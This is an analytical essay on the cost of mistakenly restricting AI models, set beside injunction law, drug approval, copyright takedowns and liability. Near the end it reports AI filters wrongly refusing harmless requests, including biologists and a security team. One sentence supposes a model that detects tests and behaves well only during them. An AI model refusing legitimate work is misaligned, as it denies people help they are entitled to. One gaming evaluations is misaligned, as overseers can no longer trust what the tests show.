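Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could eventually reach OpenAI's High danger level, and call for more investment in defences of this kind. How much these defences achieve depends on how quickly they work compared with the attack. A software company can sometimes send out a fix within days, and a bank can stop a payment in seconds, but a vaccine against a new disease takes months to develop and distribute while the disease spreads. Defences can therefore do much to make up for being unable to recall a model that helps with fraud or ordinary hacking, but far less if the model could help someone start a pandemic.

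## What does mistaken prevention cost?

Blocking a dangerous AI model prevents more harm when less can be corrected after its release. But any regulator will also block some safe models, and that is a loss too. Judges face a similar choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the other side from acting until a trial settles who is right. The judge has to decide quickly on incomplete evidence, and either decision may be wrong.

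### How judges weigh the two errors

The law professor John Leubsdorf proposed in 1978 that judges should choose whichever answer risks the smaller irreparable loss of rights. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, put much the same idea into a formula. A judge should grant the injunction only if

*P* × *Hp* > (1 − *P*) × *Hd*

*P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. *Hp* is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and *Hd* is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Both include only irreparable harm, which damages paid after the trial would not compensate for. Harm to third parties can be added to either *Hp* or *Hd*.

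In the case, a surgical stapler supplier close to bankruptcy cut off its distributor, which was holding at least $10 million of unsold stock. Damages can normally repair a financial loss on stock, but Posner treated this one as irreparable, mainly because the supplier was unlikely to be able to pay. A defendant's inability to pay therefore gives a court a reason to act before the harm, much as it gives Shavell a reason to prefer safety rules. The distributor had also posted a $5 million bond to cover the supplier's losses if the injunction proved to be a mistake, which reduced the irreparable harm to the supplier.

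In a hypothetical case, a state asks a court to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights until a trial in six months, and the state has a 40% chance of winning. If the developer publishes, there is a 5% chance that the model does $10 billion of damage that nobody can pay for, so the expected harm is $500 million. A mistaken six-month delay would cost the developer $150 million and its users $50 million. The expected loss from wrongly refusing the injunction is 0.4 × $500 million = $200 million, and the expected loss from wrongly granting it is 0.6 × $200 million = $120 million, so under the formula the court should grant the injunction.

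If the developer hosted the model instead and could switch it off after $400 million of damage, the expected harm would be only $20 million. The formula then gives $8 million against $120 million, so the court should refuse. The table shows how strong the state's legal case would have to be in each situation, with and without a bond that covers the developer's loss.

| Release | *Hp* | *Hd* | Grant if the chance of winning is above |
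|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, no bond | $500 million | $200 million | 29% |
| Open weights, with a bond | $500 million | $50 million | 9% |
| Hosted, no bond | $20 million | $200 million | 91% |
| Hosted, with a bond | $20 million | $50 million | 71% |

The bond makes a large difference because it allows money to repair most of the harm from a mistaken restriction. It does nothing for the users, who are not parties to the case. If the developer of the hosted model could pay for all $400 million of damage, the court would not count that harm and would refuse the injunction whatever the odds.

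Posner said the formula was an aid to thinking and not a new legal standard, but some of his colleagues disliked it. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will called it "intellectually diverting" and noted criticism that it took away almost all of trial judges' usual discretion. A judge will rarely know any of the three numbers, but the formula does include the probabilities that Judge Warren left out in the *Progressive* case.

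### The suits against AI developers

At least three sets of plaintiffs are asking courts to halt or restrict the development of new models. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's computer systems.

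Much of their evidence comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. This is a strong point on Posner's reasoning about insolvency, since nobody could collect damages for such a loss.

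But if *Hp* includes human extinction, then *P* × *Hp* is enormous even when the plaintiffs have a 1% chance of winning, and the formula would justify almost any order. Courts have ways to avoid this. The US Supreme Court held in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) that plaintiffs in federal court must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. In California state courts, a stronger showing of harm can make up for a weaker legal case, but only if the plaintiff has some chance of winning.

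*Hp* should also include only the harm that the order would prevent. An order against five American companies would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, so some of the danger would remain. The order would also do harm by holding back every new model from the five companies, including the safe ones. Four nonprofits could not afford a bond large enough to cover that loss.

Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, has asked for something narrower than a complete halt. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September the state moved for a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The state argued that the defendants had publicly endorsed the idea: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI could keep working under the injunction if it accepted outside checks, so a mistaken injunction would do much less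 damage than a complete halt.

OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A pause like this weakens the arguments both for and against a court order, because the danger is less urgent while the pause lasts and an order would take less away from the company. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

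A group of eight states filed a separate suit against OpenAI in October, according to Claims Journal. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that, so such an order, if read strictly, could stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models at all.

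### Why a good test can block mostly safe models

A regulator makes the judge's decision many times, so it matters how common dangerous models are. Suppose developers propose 1,000 releases, of which 10 are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would, on average, block 9 dangerous models and 49.5 safe ones (5% of 990). About 85% of the blocked models would be safe, even though the test is right about 95% of the time, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

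Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the two errors compare. Let *b* be the benefit of a safe release and *h* the net loss from a dangerous one. Blocking the flagged models does more good than harm if

9*h* > 49.5*b*, or *h* > 5.5*b*

So prevention is justified only if a missed harm is more than 5.5 times as bad as a safe release is good. That could easily be true of a model that could help with a serious attack on a power grid, but it probably isn't true of one that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

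That calculation treats a mistaken block as permanent. If the developer can later show that the model is safe and release it, losing only a tenth of the benefit, the figure falls to 0.55. Blocking would then be worthwhile even if the damage from a missed harm were only a little more than half as large as the benefit of a safe release. This is the strongest reply to people who point out how many safe models a test would stop, but it holds only if someone can eventually tell the safe models from the dangerous ones and the regulator reconsiders its decisions.

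| Dangerous models per 1,000 | Share of blocked models that are safe | How many times *b* a missed harm must cost, if blocks are permanent | The same, if a mistaken block loses a tenth of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 55.5 | 5.55 |
| 10 | 85% | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 33% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

If a second test were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, running it on the 58.5 blocked models would release about 47 safe ones and, on average, 0.9 dangerous ones. That would be worthwhile unless a missed harm is more than 52 times as large as the benefit of a safe release. In practice, two tests often share a weakness. For example, a model that detects one test and behaves well during it may also detect the other.

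The same arithmetic applies to the general halt the nonprofits requested, which is like a test that flags every model. Compared with the test above, a halt catches one more dangerous model and blocks 940 more safe ones, so it is better only if the harm from a missed dangerous model is more than 940 times the benefit of a safe release. The plaintiffs could correctly reply that human extinction is far worse than that. Their case therefore depends on whether the dangerous model that the test misses would plausibly cause a catastrophe on that scale, or would more probably cause something like last summer's break-ins.

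### When lost time cannot be made up

For many products, it is reasonable to guess that a delay loses only a tenth of the benefit. A firm that gets a better coding model in June instead of January loses some working time and then catches up. But Sunstein warns that precaution can cause irreversible losses, and this applies to delay as well as to outright refusal.

If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a month and stay in use for 50 years, a six-month delay loses only 1% of its total benefit, but that 1% is 6,000 lives. In an epidemic that lasts only a year, the same delay could lose half the benefit or more.

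In 2020 American regulators approved COVID-19 vaccines much faster than usual. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan finds that this had "unprecedented net benefits", including economic ones. Mistaken caution would have done irreversible harm, because people would have died waiting for a vaccine.

Few AI models are as close to saving lives as a finished vaccine. A model might suggest a promising molecule, but chemists then have to make it and doctors have to run trials that take years. If there were a 1% chance that a blocked model would have brought the treatment above forward by six months, the expected loss from blocking the model would be 60 lives, compared with 6,000 if the six-month gain were certain. That is still a serious loss, and a regulator should count it.

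Substitutes also reduce this loss. Withholding a model's weights does little to slow research when scientists can use a hosted version of the same model or a rival that is nearly as good. It is inconsistent to argue that blocking a release would be disastrous for medicine because nothing else is as good, and also pointless against criminals because they have plenty of alternatives, unless criminals can find substitutes more easily than scientists can. Sometimes they can, because they ignore licence terms that a hospital has to obey.

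### What drug approval has cost

The best measurements of the harm from mistaken prevention come from medicine. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to about 17 in the late 1960s.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out whether the law had helped or hurt patients. It had saved them money by keeping some useless drugs off the market, but it had also kept off useful ones and reduced competition. He concluded that the losses were much larger than the gains, and that the net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on everything Americans spent on drugs.

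Economists including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975), challenged the study, which has at least two weak points. The number of new drugs had already started to fall before the law passed. New drugs per dollar of research also fell in Britain, where companies did not yet have to prove that a drug worked. Henry Grabowski and colleagues later found that this fall during the 1960s was about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States, which suggests that the law was a large part of the explanation but not all of it.

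Peltzman also inferred the value of new drugs from how much people bought once doctors had some experience with them. This inference is much less reliable if doctors don't soon learn which drugs work. Many patients recover without treatment, so it is easy to credit a useless pill. A similar problem would arise with AI, because high demand for a model shows that customers like it but doesn't show that it is safe for other people.

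A more recent approach is to vary the strictness of drug trials by disease. A type I error means approving a drug that does not work, and a type II error means rejecting one that does. The FDA normally accepts a 2.5% chance of a type I error. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated how much each error would harm patients with a given disease, and chose the threshold that minimized total expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best threshold was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was below 2.5%. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a revised version in the *Journal of Econometrics* using the same method.

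A trial large enough to detect an effective drug 90% of the time under the usual rule leads the regulator to reject the other 10% of effective drugs. If the regulator relaxed the threshold to 27.9%, it would reject only about 0.4% of them, but it would also approve about 25 more of every 100 useless drugs it tested. If effective and useless drugs were equally common, the change would be worthwhile when rejecting an effective drug did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as approving a useless one. The harm probably is that lopsided for patients who would otherwise die within a year.

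These estimates count only the patients who take the drug or go without it. Blocking an AI model can also protect people who would never have used it, so the result for pancreatic cancer does not justify lax tests of open weights. As with drugs, though, a single threshold will usually be too strict for some models and too lax for others. A regulator could reasonably accept weaker evidence of safety for a model that reads cancer scans than for one that designs viruses.

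Regulators are slow to let the threshold vary, even with decades of data. In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers already knew. These methods would make it easier to weigh the two errors differently for each disease. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the draft's first design approach calibrates to the type I error rate, the traditional starting point.

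### Lawful posts and refused questions

Takedown rules produce mistaken restrictions on a much larger scale. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample of more than 1,800 copyright removal requests in 2016, most of them to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter raised some question about their validity.

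Appeals give another, very loose estimate of the error rate. YouTube reported 722 million automated copyright claims in the first half of 2021, most of which redirected a video's advertising income instead of removing the video. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million claims and won 60%, or about 2.2 million, so at least 0.3% of all claims were wrong. The true figure could be higher, since many people don't know that they can object or don't think it worth the trouble. But it is very unlikely to be near 60%, because people mostly dispute claims they think are mistaken.

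The Take It Down Act gives platforms a strong reason to remove too much. If a moderator thinks a report has only a 5% chance of being valid, and ignoring a valid report would cost the platform $50,000, then keeping the post up has an expected cost of $2,500. The post earns the platform only a few cents, so the platform would delete it. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the material no formal right to have it restored.

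For intimate images, erring towards removal still seems right. A platform can restore a lawful photograph the next day with little harm, whereas a fake nude may reach hundreds of people in that time. The reasoning is weaker for a video of police violence posted the night before an election. Quick removal would do much less damage if the law also required platforms to restore lawful material quickly.

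AI models make a smaller version of the same error when they mistakenly refuse requests. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters designed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The filters cut the success rate of a large set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later the company reported that a newer version refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

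Those rates are more serious than they sound, for two reasons. First, dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, the 2025 filter refuses about 380 harmless requests for each dangerous one that arrives, and the newer filter refuses about 50. Second, the refusals fall unevenly across users. A filter for biological weapons will rarely refuse someone asking for a recipe. If biologists send 1% of all requests and receive all the mistaken refusals, an overall rate of 0.38% means that 38% of their requests are mistakenly refused, and a rate of 0.05% means that 5% are. An average over all users is therefore a poor guide to whether a safeguard is tolerable for the people it affects most.

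In July 2026, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's security team analyse a real attack, and the team had to use an open-weight model instead. OpenAI now gives security workers who verify their identity wider access to its models. That should reduce mistaken refusals without helping anonymous attackers much, although it leaves out volunteers who can't easily prove what they do.

Users can see when a model refuses a request, and they can reword it, complain or try another provider, so most mistaken refusals are easy to correct. This is a good reason to tolerate more errors from a filter on a hosted model than from a rule that prevents a model's release.

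### Liability also stops safe activity

Fear of lawsuits can also make a company give up a safe product, and the clearest evidence comes from medical implants. Around 1990, a company that made jaw implants went bankrupt after many of them failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer in the implants and could afford to pay. DuPont mostly won, but the cases took years, and DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by about 35% relative to the other devices, while patenting of the polymers themselves did not change significantly.

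The suppliers had other customers, so leaving a small market cost them little. The makers and users of implants lost far more. In 1998 Congress passed a law that shielded suppliers of raw materials from most such claims.

The same thing could happen in AI. If a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model, harms someone and goes bankrupt, the victim has a strong reason to sue the company that trained the original model. That company might respond by no longer publishing weights, even for safe models, because it earns little from the people who download them. Withholding a safe model would be a mistake, but withholding a dangerous one is what supporters of liability want.

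The study is limited as evidence of harm to patients, because a patent may never become a product and some of the missing implants might have been bad. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of medical devices, Galasso and Luo (2024) found more mixed effects. Lawsuits reduced the number of new devices in the affected category, but the decline did not spread to other categories, the companies did not patent less, and they seem to have developed safer devices. Liability can therefore redirect research as well as suppress it. It seems to do the most damage when it falls on a company that has little control over the risk and little to gain from staying in the market.

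### Who notices each error

Patients injured by an approved drug are much easier to identify than those who die because a regulator rejected a drug that would have worked. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore be too strict, even without meaning to be.

Suppose that allowing a dangerous model does as much harm as blocking a safe one. An official should then block a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. But if people notice every missed harm and only one mistaken restriction in ten, an official who minimises expected blame will block any model with more than about a 9% chance of being dangerous.

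This bias could be weaker in AI than in medicine, or even reversed. The developer of a blocked model knows what it has lost and can afford lawyers and lobbyists to say so. Many victims of a released model, like the defrauded pensioner, will never trace their injury to it. Officials might therefore hear mostly from developers.

Officials are likely to be too cautious about conspicuous disasters, such as a chemical attack, because they fear blame. They should probably have to publish an estimate of what people lose from each refusal. Officials are more likely to be too lax about small harms spread over many people, such as fraud, and would probably learn more from surveying victims than from waiting for complaints.

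### What data would settle it

Mistaken restriction is hard to measure because nobody gets to see the blocked model operate safely, whereas people may eventually find out if a regulator releases a dangerous one. A regulator that counts only the disasters it allowed will keep making its test stricter.

Testers can estimate an evaluation's error rates by building models whose danger they already know. They could train some to have a hazardous ability and leave others without it, then give them all to an evaluator without saying which are which. They could then count how many dangerous models the evaluator caught and how many safe ones it flagged. If the evaluator examined 59 safe models and flagged none, we could be about 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 5%. But artificial examples may be easier to classify than a real model with a danger nobody has thought of.

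Real cases would also help show whether blocking a model was a mistake. When a regulator blocks a model and a rival later publishes one with the same abilities, researchers can see what people do with it. A regulator could also allow limited hosted use of some randomly chosen borderline models, and compare how many cause trouble with how many the test predicted would. It could not safely do this by releasing weights, because they could not be recalled if a model proved harmful.

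The break-even figure depends much more on the false-alarm rate and the share of models that are dangerous than on the share of dangerous models the test catches. Suppose evaluators tried the test from the earlier example on ten dangerous models and it caught nine. With so few models, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Across that range, the break-even figure falls only from about 9 to 5 times the benefit of a safe release. It falls from 11 to 1.1 times if the false-alarm rate is 1% instead of 10%, and from 55 to 0.5 times if 100 models in 1,000 are dangerous instead of 1.

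It would therefore be most useful to learn how common dangerous models are among those that developers want to release, and then how often the test flags safe ones. Developers could supply much of the evidence by reporting the result, the length of any delay and the findings of later testing for every model they test, including those they withhold.
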